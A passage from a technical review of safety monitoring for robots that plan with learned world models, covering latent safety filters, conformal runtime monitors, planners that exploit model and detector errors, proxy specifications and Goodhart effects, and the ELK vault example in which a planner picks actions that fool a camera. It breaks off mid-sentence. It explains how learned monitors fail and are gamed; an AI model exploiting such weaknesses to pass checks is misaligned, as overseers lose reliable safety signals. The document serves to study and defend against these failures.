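LatentCBF, the method in the paper, trains such a score from the same safe and unsafe labels. Its loss has three parts. The first raises the average score of safe latent states and lowers that of unsafe ones. The second draws random points on straight lines between safe and unsafe latent states and penalizes the score if its slope there differs from a chosen value $\beta$. Adding a constant to the score changes neither of these parts, so the third fixes the position of zero by penalizing scores with the wrong sign.

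On a simulated car that had to avoid two round obstacles, the slope penalty reduced the largest jump in the score between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, while F1 was similar (0.991 with the penalty and 0.981 without it). With the penalty, the barrier filter's changes to the steering were 45 percent smaller than those of a switching filter, and all 100 runs stayed safe. Without it, they were 13 percent smaller, and 97 runs stayed safe. Part of the difference between those percentages arose because the switching filter made larger changes with the penalty than without it. The barrier filter's own average change fell only from 1.3 to 1.1 when the penalty was added.

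The benefit was clearer on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, with 60 trials per method. The unfiltered controller spilled in 62 percent of trials. All the filters prevented spills, but the switching filter and the barrier filter without the slope penalty succeeded in 38 percent of trials and failed to lift the bag in the rest. LatentCBF succeeded in 80 percent.

A limited slope does give the score's size some meaning. If the slope never exceeds $\beta$, an imagined latent state within $\eta$ of the correct one has a score within $\beta\eta$ of the correct state's score. With $\beta = 2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the $\varepsilon$-error theorem applies with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A plan whose robustness value is above 0.1 would then also pass if the classifier scored the encodings of what really happens. This protects the verdict against errors in the predicted dynamics, but a real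 spill still passes if the classifier gives it a high score. The training penalty also doesn't guarantee the slope limit; it only encourages it at sampled points. Nakamura and colleagues state that they cannot give formal safety guarantees because they rely on learned latent states, learned dynamics and reinforcement learning.

### Predicting physical margins from images

When the predicate has a physical definition, engineers can train a network to predict $h$ itself. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) do this in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* for formulas about the recent past, such as "the robot has had enough clearance in front throughout the last 16 steps". Operators may change the formula during a mission, so one trained monitor has to work for a family of formulas.

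Hoxha and colleagues compare two monitors. In both, an image network compresses four frames into a latent vector of 128 numbers, and a second component turns this vector into robustness values. The second component is trained on true values computed from the physical state. The rolling monitor predicts the current values of seven predicates, such as clearance in front and to each side, and stores them as the robot moves. The semantic-basis monitor predicts 70 values for whole time windows, with an "always" and an "eventually" value for each of the seven predicates and each of five window lengths. Taking minima and maxima of these values gives the robustness value of any formula that joins such statements with "and" and "or".

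Each of the 70 statements is itself a formula that an operator could ask about, so any representation that supports the whole family must determine all 70 values.

To calibrate, the team measures how much the network overestimates each value in held-out episodes. It scales these errors, takes the largest in each episode and uses conformal prediction to find a margin that covers a new episode's error with 90 percent probability. Subtracting this margin from every predicted value gives lower bounds on the true values, and the minima and maxima of these bounds are lower bounds on the minima and maxima of the true values. One calibration therefore covers all the formulas at once, without a union bound. Engineers who need one formula can calibrate on just the values it uses and get a smaller margin.

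The weaker version of the guarantee covers a randomly chosen moment of a new episode, and the stronger version covers every moment. The table gives results for the weaker version, calibrated for a single formula, in a simulation of a robot crossing a junction among pedestrians. The front-clearance rule was true throughout, so an ideal monitor would certify 100 percent of moments.

| Steps back | Margin, rolling | Margin, semantic basis | Certified, rolling | Certified, semantic basis |
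|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 60.0% | 87.4% |

The rolling monitor's task is easier to learn, but its margin has to cover the worst estimate in the window, so the margin grows with the window's length. The semantic-basis monitor predicts the window's minimum directly. Under the stronger guarantee, its margin for 16 steps rose from 0.56 to 5.61, and it certified only 36.5 percent of moments.

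A second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, rendered as simple overhead images. One safety rule held at 96 percent of moments. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85 percent of all moments, and 98.5 percent of its certificates were correct, but it also certified 32 percent of the moments when the rule was broken. The 90 percent guarantee permits this because violations made up only 4 percent of moments, so the monitor could have certified all of them without exceeding its error allowance. Under the stronger guarantee, it issued no false certificates but certified only 52 percent of moments.

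The network in these tests learned its latent vector for this purpose, but Hoxha and colleagues note that a pretrained image encoder could supply the vector instead, and only the prediction component would need retraining. A world model's encoder could presumably work too, if it preserves the relevant distances. Calibration still requires the true physical state, and the guarantee assumes that new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes. The guarantee covers only values predicted from real images, so a planner would need a separate calibration for imagined states.

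### Bounding the robustness value of a forecast

A monitor that warns in advance has to estimate the robustness value of a run that isn't finished. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, predict the rest of the run and compute the formula's value on the prediction. On held-out runs, they record how far this value exceeds the true one, $\hat\rho - \rho$, and conformal prediction turns these errors into a margin $C$ such that

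$$P(\rho \ge \hat\rho - C) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If $\hat\rho - C$ is positive, the monitor reports that the run will satisfy the formula. Each run contributes one number, so the method doesn't need a worst-case bound for every predicate at every step.

The calibration runs often come from a simulator that differs from the real system. Zhao and colleagues allow for this if engineers can put an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions. In one example, an aircraft had to stay above 60 feet and the monitor was allowed to be wrong in 20 percent of cases. The estimated distance was 0.142, so the shift could account for 14.2 of those 20 percentage points, and the margin had to cover about 94 percent of the calibration errors instead of 80 percent. In tests, the monitor reached its 80 percent target with the larger margin and missed it with the ordinary one. If the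 distance is as large as the permitted failure rate, the margin becomes infinite.

A single value doesn't identify which requirement is at risk. Another version of the method computes a lower bound for every predicate at every future step and combines these bounds by the usual rules. This shows where a violation may occur but makes the result more cautious. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also works from a region of possible futures. It takes the lowest robustness value in that region and overrides the controller if the value is negative.

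Lin and colleagues studied cases where the shift is too large for such a correction. They argue for monitoring the robustness value instead of raising an alarm at every unfamiliar input, because a controller may cope with unfamiliar conditions. When they changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a cartpole simulation, many runs looked nothing like the training runs but still had high robustness values.

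Their monitor forecasts the next five steps. Once those steps have passed, it compares the predicted robustness value with the real one and adjusts its margin by adaptive conformal inference, the method that Huriot and colleagues used for safety filters. The guarantee holds under any shift, but only as an average over time. With the paper's settings, the margin covers the error on at least a fraction $0.9 - 21/T$ of the first $T$ steps, which is 79.5 percent for a 200-step run.

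Lin and colleagues also retrained the predictor on runs where its errors had been large. The table gives recall and then precision for predicted collisions. The first two columns are for a small simulated racing car in a hallway with a faulty distance sensor. The last column is for a car on a track with up to five other cars, after training with one other car.

| Monitor | Five sensor rays missing | Noisy sensor | Up to five other cars |
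|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

With five rays missing, the adaptive margin alone still missed 44 percent of violations. Its guarantee counts all steps equally, so errors can concentrate in the few steps before a collision. Retraining the predictor helped more in that case but caused more false alarms.

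The faulty sensor affected only the car's controller. Lin and colleagues assume the monitor has error-free data on the car's state, the map and the obstacles, so it always gets the true robustness value five steps later. A monitor that used a learned predicate would have only the detector's own later reading for comparison, so it would share the weakness of Huriot and colleagues' filter.

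## What happens when a planner searches against learned safety labels?

A planner compares many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Some plans score well because they are good, and others only because the model overestimates how good they are. Choosing the highest score favors both kinds, so overestimates are more common among selected plans than among random ones. A detector's error rate on recorded or random plans is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on the plans a robot carries out.

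Suppose a planner in the maze discards every plan that the detector labels unsafe and ranks the rest by how soon the ball reaches the goal. Among random plans that pass, 1 percent are missed hazards in which the ball clips the block. Cutting close to the block saves time, so suppose a missed hazard is five times as likely as a safe plan to survive a round of selection. If each new round of candidates resembles the survivors of the last, the odds of a missed hazard grow fivefold per round:

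$$\frac{1}{99} \;\to\; \frac{5}{99} \;\to\; \frac{25}{99} \;\to\; \frac{125}{99}.$$

After three rounds, missed hazards make up 56 percent of the plans. The detector hasn't changed, and missed hazards would still make up 1 percent of plans in a random test. If missed hazards were no faster than safe plans, their share would stay at 1 percent, so the increase depends on whether the planner prefers the routes where the detector makes errors.

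*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also describes the risk that a planner minimizing a learned cost in latent space will concentrate its search on model errors that are rare in the training data.

### Longer searches, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect on published world models. In their Wall task, an agent must go through a door between two rooms, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is closest to the encoding of a goal image. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted final states are closest to that encoding, fits a probability distribution to them and draws the next 300 from it. The agent normally carries out the mean of the last distribution after 30 rounds, but Tian and colleagues tested the current plan in the simulator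 after every round, on 148 problems.

The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds and fell to 39 percent after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered success to 28 percent. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in the first 30 rounds, but its final plans failed on 64 of them. Tian and colleagues call such plans adversarial, by analogy with images optimized to fool a classifier.

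They ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, some of which used a related sampling method called MPPI. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent, and in two of those it failed on none.

Tian and colleagues compared predicted and true costs for 50 candidates from the same round on Wall. At round 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85 percent as large as the predicted difference. At round 20, it was only 44 percent as large, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of model error.

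On Wall, the cause was a mistake in the training labels. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and had a normal validation loss, but it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position for each action. The planner exploited this error, and its final plans used actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82 percent, and the share of solved problems on which the final plan failed dropped from 52 to 5 percent.

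### Comparing a plan's actions with its predictions

Rejecting adversarial plans after the search would require a score that separates them from good ones. Tian and colleagues evaluated several candidates by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost had an AUC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training state had AUCs of 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted final states looked like the goal, so these states were similar for good and adversarial plans.

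The planned actions provide additional information. Tian and colleagues trained a small network $g$ on recorded transitions to estimate, from two consecutive latent states, the action that led from one to the other. The world models in these tests predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same next state. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five, $s(a_t)$. For a plan of $H$ such blocks, the mismatch is

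$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\rVert^2.$$

A large $r$ means the planned actions would not normally cause the imagined changes. The planner adds a multiple of $r$ to the predicted cost of every candidate throughout the search. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check, because it goes from actions to imagined states and back. The table gives the share of problems solved without replanning.

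| Planner | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Limiting the actions helped on Wall but not on Cube, where the adversarial plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On Wall, a penalty for disagreement among five world models raised success to 61 percent. The round-trip check added at most 3.1 percent to planning time. It did not significantly help planners that rarely produced adversarial plans, and in one of those cases success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

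All these results concern penalties for missing a goal, not safety. The selection effect also applies to safety labels, because it requires only a learned score with errors and a search that favors some of those errors, but the percentages do not carry over. A safety label often acts as a constraint, so the planner gains nothing from raising the safety score of a plan that already passes. Optimizing for the goal then favors plans that score well on it but contain hazards the label missed.

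Replanning also helps less with safety than with reaching goals, because a robot can often recover from a plan that misses the goal but can't undo a collision. When the agent on Wall could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds, it reached 88 percent of its goals without the check and 89 percent with it.

The round-trip check targets errors in the predicted dynamics. If the world model correctly predicts that the ball hits the block but the detector mislabels that state as safe, the actions still match the predicted states and the check misses the detector's error.

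### Evidence from safety costs

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that maximize reward while keeping an expected safety cost below a limit. They prove a bound on the real cost of a policy that was optimized in a learned model:

$$J_{\text{real}} \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,d(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

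Here $c$ is the safety cost of one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d$ measures the difference between the predicted and real distributions of the next state, and $\beta$ limits how much that difference can change future cost. A policy that stays below the cost limit in the model can still exceed it in reality because of the model error in the second term. That term is averaged over the states the chosen policy visits in the model, so low error on the training data doesn't ensure that it is small. The bound covers only errors in the dynamics and assumes that $c$ is correct.

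Since $d$ is unknown, Ma and colleagues add a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost. In small environments, the penalty is $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.05 for an action tried four times and 0.01 for one tried a hundred times. After each episode, the method raises $\kappa$ if the real cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

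In 100 random gridworlds, agents without a penalty more often chose policies that broke the limit during training than agents with any of the tested penalties. Agents with the adjustable penalty never broke it. For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, fewer than two of 100 training episodes broke the limit on average. The method worked less well for a simulated racing car that had to learn from images without ever skidding. The car skidded in about 93 of its 200 training episodes. The adjustment requires a trustworthy measurement of the real cost, which a robot with only a learned detector doesn't have.

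*SafeDreamer* (2023) plans with learned models of both reward and safety cost, using a constrained version of the cross-entropy method. According to Ma and colleagues, if enough candidate plans satisfy the cost limit, this method keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. The first rule favors high-reward plans whose hazards the cost model missed, while the second directly favors plans whose safety cost the model underestimates.

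*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, notes that a model whose confidence is accurate on average may still be overconfident about the plans a planner selects. It found few experiments in these works that measured both the model's confidence about hazardous actions and the real risk of the selected plans. The claim that planners strongly select for missed hazards therefore rests largely on the general argument and on results for goal costs.

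### A safe planner that did not exploit the model more

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no sign that a planner that follows gradients finds model errors more efficiently than one that samples, though one might expect it to. In the experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones. A learned function estimated the distance to the nearest hazard from the latent state, and the planner had to keep this distance above a chosen margin. The gradient-based planner started from a plan found by a small MPPI search and improved it step by step.

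Younger compared the return each planner's model predicted with the return the robot actually received. With ten-step plans, the predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for all the planners. The gradient-based planner with a sampled start had no larger an overestimate than the sampling planners. This comparison didn't test safety labels, and it doesn't rule out that all the planners exploit the model to a similar degree.

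The results for the safety constraint are more direct evidence. With a margin of at least 0.1 meters, plans that met the learned constraint were followed by a violation within ten steps in 0.04 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for plans that did not. Between 93 and 98 percent of each planner's violations came after a plan that the model had flagged. The robot carried out those plans because it had no backup controller. Missed hazards therefore caused only a small part of the violations in this setting.

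The margin seems to have been important. Without one, 97 percent of planning steps in one of the two tasks ended in a plan that met the learned constraint, yet 57 percent of episodes ended in a violation. With no margin, the planner may steer up to the estimated edge of a hazard, where even a small error can cause a violation. A margin of 0.5 meters reduced violations to 7 percent of episodes. On the other task, which had more obstacles, the same margin left too little room, and violations were more common than with no margin.

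More sampling did not make the robot safer. On the first task, when the planner drew 128 times as many candidates, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 18 to 26 percent with the cross-entropy method and from 23 to 24 percent with MPPI. We would expect the selection effect to cause increases like these, but with 120 episodes per setting, they could be due to chance.

Younger's detector also had advantages that a spill classifier would lack. It learned from measured distances instead of true-or-false labels, and the robot's observations included those distances.

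### Training detectors on imagined states

Classifiers for latent safety filters typically learn from encodings of real observations, but a planner applies them to imagined states. Singh measured the effect of this mismatch in the two-room environment, again for a goal cost. A small neural network learned to estimate how many steps apart two recorded images were. With an accurate world model, the network's average error was 3 percent higher when one of the two latent states was imagined. With a second model, whose one-step prediction error was about 3.5 times as large, the error was 74 percent higher (18.0 frames instead of 10.4).

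Singh then retrained the network for the less accurate model on both real and imagined states. The world model produced the imagined states by starting from a recorded image and predicting what would follow under the recorded actions, so the correct answer was known. This reduced the gap from 74 to 11 percent. But a planner using the retrained network reached only 34 percent of distant goals, compared with 70 percent for one that used a linear probe to read positions from the latent states. Singh attributes this to the network extrapolating badly when imagined states drift away from real encodings, while a linear probe degrades more gradually. Selection may also contribute, because the planner tries actions that are not in the recordings.

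Engineers can train a safety classifier in the same way by giving each imagined state the label of the image recorded at that moment. If the model predicts that the ball stops short of the block but the real ball hits it, the label is "contact". The classifier can then learn to label similar predictions as contact. However, if the same imagined state also arises in runs where the real ball stops short, no single label is right for both outcomes. Younger trained the distance estimate on imagined states too, which may be one reason it worked well as a warning signal.

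### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

A latent safety filter searches against learned labels too, because its value function and backup policy both look for the action with the highest predicted safety value. Suppose a collision is unavoidable, the robot has ten possible actions, and for each one the model has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly imagining an escape. The chance that at least one action seems to lead to safety is

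$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

In those cases, the filter considers the state safe and the backup policy tries the imaginary escape.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show such an escape. They trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving into the region, it predicted that the car would jump out to a safe position.

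Their filter, UNISafe, treats unreliable predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and $u$ measures how much they disagree beyond the randomness that each one expects. The safety score becomes

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classifier score, $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ is the highest disagreement allowed. A state is safe only if the classifier accepts it and the networks roughly agree on the transition that led to it. The value function learns from this combined score, so the backup policy gains nothing from escapes about which the networks disagree.

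A filter that checks only the predicted state would miss the jumping car, because the car's final position is ordinary. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter that flagged unusual predicted states missed 44 percent of unsafe states. UNISafe, which also considers the action, missed 5 percent.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 runs, the controller failed in 41 percent without a filter, 30 percent with the ordinary latent safety filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. The success rates were 58, 68 and 72 percent, respectively. UNISafe replaced about 38 percent of the actions and left 8 percent of runs unfinished, compared with 7 percent and 1 percent for the ordinary filter.

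Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on runs like those in the training data. This limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar ones. The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction about a familiar transition.

### Using the errors the robot has observed

Cao and Bansal found this weakness when they tested a slippery zone. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed after the car sped up, because the networks had all learned from the same dry-road data. Huriot and colleagues' adaptive filter also reacted too late, because the learned safety values it compares stayed consistent with each other despite the wrong dynamics.

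Cao and Bansal's filter measures how far each imagined latent state was from the encoding of what then happened. From these errors, adaptive conformal inference computes a radius $q$ for the next prediction. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert \le q} V(z).$$

This search also runs against a learned function, but it looks for low safety values, so the errors it finds make the filter too cautious, not too permissive. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, the filter's threshold is 0.15, and the lowest value within the radius is 0.1. The ordinary filter would accept the action, but this one would switch to the backup policy. Held-out runs set an upper limit on $q$, because a very large radius would include latent states that correspond to no real situation.

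In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods tested, with a similar success rate. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the length of the model's time steps, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new filter but often stopped the robot before it finished the task, and the new filter had the highest success rate.

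They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. The arm replayed recorded actions, some from throws that had missed the can. With delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many of these failures as the next-best filter. Each decision took about 40 milliseconds instead of 18, which was still fast enough for the robot.

The filter can respond to a model error only after some of it has appeared in the observations, so it may respond too late to correct a sudden first error. The guarantee on the radius is also weak. With the settings for the real arm, it allows the true latent state to lie outside the radius in about 45 percent of the steps of a long run, and this limit holds with only 75 percent probability. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter intervenes. The radius depends only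 on errors in predicted latent states, so it doesn't grow when the model correctly predicts a spill that the classifier labels safe.

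## Who decides what the predicate should mean?

Someone has to turn a harm into a labeling rule, and if that rule is incomplete, a detector can reproduce its labels perfectly and still miss the harm. In the robot experiments, the rule was usually written by a researcher who needed a workable definition. Kim and colleagues, whose robot arm heated wax and poured rice, state their rules precisely enough that readers can see what each one leaves out.

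### What a proof about a proxy establishes

Kim and colleagues counted the wax as overheated when the mean brightness of the wax region in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The camera covered temperatures from 57 to 77°C, so on a linear scale this corresponds to $57 + 0.75 \times 20 = 72$°C. But the rule concerns an average. Suppose a fifth of the wax is at 77°C, with a brightness of 1, and the rest is at 68°C, with a brightness of 0.55. The mean is

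$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.64,$$

and the label is "safe". If the camera shows everything above 77°C as 1, the hot fifth could be at 120°C without changing the label.

The team counted a spill when more than five grains of rice were visible outside the bottle in the color image. They required visible grains so that the color camera could identify every failure, which suited an experiment about predicting spills. Grains that land out of view therefore don't count. The rule also doesn't depend on what the bottle contains, although five spilled tablets of a strong medicine may be harmful in a way that five grains of rice are not.

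Both rules are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for the harm people care about. If the grounding condition holds for "overheated", a proof of $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{overheated}$ establishes that the mean brightness never exceeds 0.75. To conclude that the wax never burns, engineers need a further premise: every reachable state in which the wax burns is also one in which the proxy is true. The model checker can't test this premise, because burning isn't one of its propositions. For probabilities,

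$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{proxy true at some point}) + P(\text{harm, proxy never true}).$$

If the model checker correctly returns 0.001 for the first term and undetected hot spots burn the wax in 1 percent of runs, the bound is 0.011. A better encoder, detector or proof can reduce only the first term.

A planner can also increase the second term. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a proxy may track harm reliably in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. It cites Goodhart's law, that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. If strongly heating one edge of the pan is the fastest way to melt the wax, a planner that only has to keep the mean low may do that.

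A false alarm shows how a rule can omit something its designers never considered. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Officials dismissed the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. John Wentworth's *The Moonrise Problem*, which takes the story from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, points out that verifying the station's software wouldn't have helped. Verification compares a program with its specification, and engineers who forget the moon when they write the program will probably forget it in the specification too.

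### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related question in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A computer manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and people interpret the results. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for.

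Harnad's proposed solution grounds symbols in sensory input. Iconic representations are analogs of what reaches the sense organs, and they let a system judge how similar two inputs are. Categorical representations are innate or learned detectors that pick out the features shared by all members of a category. They let the system identify a horse as a horse, for example, and so ground the symbol "horse". The system can then combine a basic set of grounded symbols to build the rest, according to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023).

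A predicate detector trained on labeled data does much of what Harnad wanted from a categorical representation, because it connects "contact" to camera images instead of to other symbols. Temporal logic then combines predicates into formulas, so the meaning of $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{contact}$ follows from that of "contact". Labeled data therefore solves the physical-reference part of the symbol grounding problem, at least for situations like the labeled ones.

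Training a detector on annotated examples of spills doesn't make the predicate's meaning intrinsic. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes intrinsic meaning as meaning that representations have independently of how outsiders interpret them. Here, the annotators decided what counts as a spill, and the detector learned whatever feature separated their examples. How an internal state can be about anything at all is a more general question, and *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) notes that Harnad's definition of grounding doesn't specifically aim to answer it.

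People read safety proofs, so a safety predicate should mean what those readers mean by it. It doesn't need a meaning independent of theirs. The practical danger is that the detector's category could match the human concept on every labeled example but differ from it on other inputs.

### Specifying pixels or specifying behavior

Badithela and colleagues, citing earlier work by Dreossi and colleagues, consider it unrealistic to formally define "pedestrian" over images for human-level perception, because images have so many dimensions. Such a definition might avoid the need for labels, but it would have to cover every posture, coat, distance and sun angle, and exclude statues and posters. Engineers who could write it would have little need to train a classifier. Researchers have written temporal-logic rules for streams of image data, but they have to formalize the rules by hand for each scenario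 and may still leave out some desired properties.

The alternative is to specify what the whole system must do, such as keep 5 meters away from obstacles. This rule is short and is defined in terms of physical distance, not pixels. A perception error that doesn't affect safety, such as mistaking a pedestrian for another object when the car brakes for both, doesn't violate it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can formalize safety for an autonomous vehicle even when they can't formally define correct object detection.

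The argument is convincing where a simulator or a hand-built model supplies the distances. In a latent world model, the rule still needs a learned detector to identify the states in which an obstacle is less than 5 meters away. The system-level rule helps even then, because it gives the detector a physical quantity to match and shows which of its errors matter. But it doesn't determine what counts as an obstacle. If every plastic bag counts, the car will stop needlessly, and if no low, soft object counts, it may hit an animal.

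### Proofs over models that people can read

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, or bounds the probability that it does. They rank ways of building the verifier, specification and world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Most latent world models are trained black-box simulators, which are at Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited.

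Specifications fall on a scale from Level 0 to Level 7. Level 4 covers logical formulas whose neural components link human concepts to physical states, such as temporal logic with neural detectors for its propositions. At Level 5, AI systems assemble the specification from parts that people have audited. Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.

The best argument for readable models is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model lets other people check them. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Outsiders can read a predicate like "mean brightness above 0.75" and object to it, but they can't do this with the weights of a spill classifier.

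The model doesn't have to predict everything exactly, either. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of proving that a virus can't infect people. Simulating a whole human body would be hopeless, so Ammann suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approving the virus only if no pair would let it enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but such false alarms don't undermine the proof. The predicate is still a proxy, because a DNA sequence that encodes a toxin could do harm without infecting any cell.

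Critics doubt that such examples extend far. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) observes that today's drones don come with proofs that they can't cause harm, nor do DNA synthesizers come with proofs that they can't make smallpox. Dickson argues that because such proofs would be so valuable, several would already exist if they were remotely practical. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyze specific threats directly.

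Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a conservative model can still support true statements about the world. She considers the proposal a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, and a poor one for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. The original paper applies the proposal more broadly. One of its examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but doesn't define harm.

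### Learned models that a verifier can check

Delgrange's 2026 proposal for "foundation world models" has the agent learn its own verifiable model instead of relying on people to write one. In the warehouse example, an agent trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the agent has never seen them there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the model has too little data about it. The proposal's main attraction is that the agent can learn about a changing environment and still limit its claims to the parts it has enough data about.

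The formula may come from the user, or a language model may generate it from the agent's experience. When a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model revises the specification, writes a new program that serves as a world model and sends it to the verifier. Delgrange acknowledges that "specification drift" can amplify errors in this loop. Suppose a revision changes "collision" to "collision above walking speed" because slow contact with boxes is harmless. The verifier could then correctly approve a plan in which the robot slowly pushes a worker against a shelf. Measuring the model's error wouldn't reveal the problem, because that error concerns the environment, not the user's intentions. A person would have to approve each change to the meaning of a safety proposition. The proposal is a research agenda, so no experiment yet shows how often this drift would occur.

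### Finding the concept inside the model

Wentworth starts with a hazard that has no useful labels. A warning system should recognize the start of a nuclear exchange, but the only real examples are Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which are probably misleading for a modern conflict. Engineers could invent training examples, but they would leave out moonrises for the same reason they left them out of the specification.

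Wentworth therefore imagines a future model that learns to predict many kinds of raw data, such as satellite images, radar readings and newspaper headlines. To predict them well, the model would presumably need some internal variable for whether a nuclear exchange has begun. The task is to find that variable and prove that it matches the human concept. Wentworth assumes that the model predicts well even in unfamiliar situations, and suggests two properties to prove.

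The first is that the variable belongs to a real pattern in the data, which any better model would have to preserve wherever that pattern has predicted correctly. General relativity, for example, agrees with Newton's theory of gravity wherever Newton's predictions were accurate. The second is that many different systems, including the human brain, would represent the variable separately from everything else. If data fall into clear clusters, for instance, almost any good predictor will benefit from tracking which cluster a data point belongs to.

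The idea is attractive because, if both properties held, the predicate's meaning would not depend on how a classifier happened to extrapolate from its labels. But Wentworth presents it as a sketch and isn't sure that the list of properties is right. Today's latent world models also often don't meet the starting assumption. For example, the basic model for the maze left out the block, so its latent state contained no concept of touching the block.

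### What is true and what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a case in which the model does contain the relevant fact. In their example, a vault protects a diamond, and a world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A planner then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and put a fake in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the model must in some sense represent the theft.

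The researchers want to train a "reporter", which reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A safety detector on latent states is a reporter for one question. The training labels come from situations that people understand fully. Two very different reporters would fit these labels:

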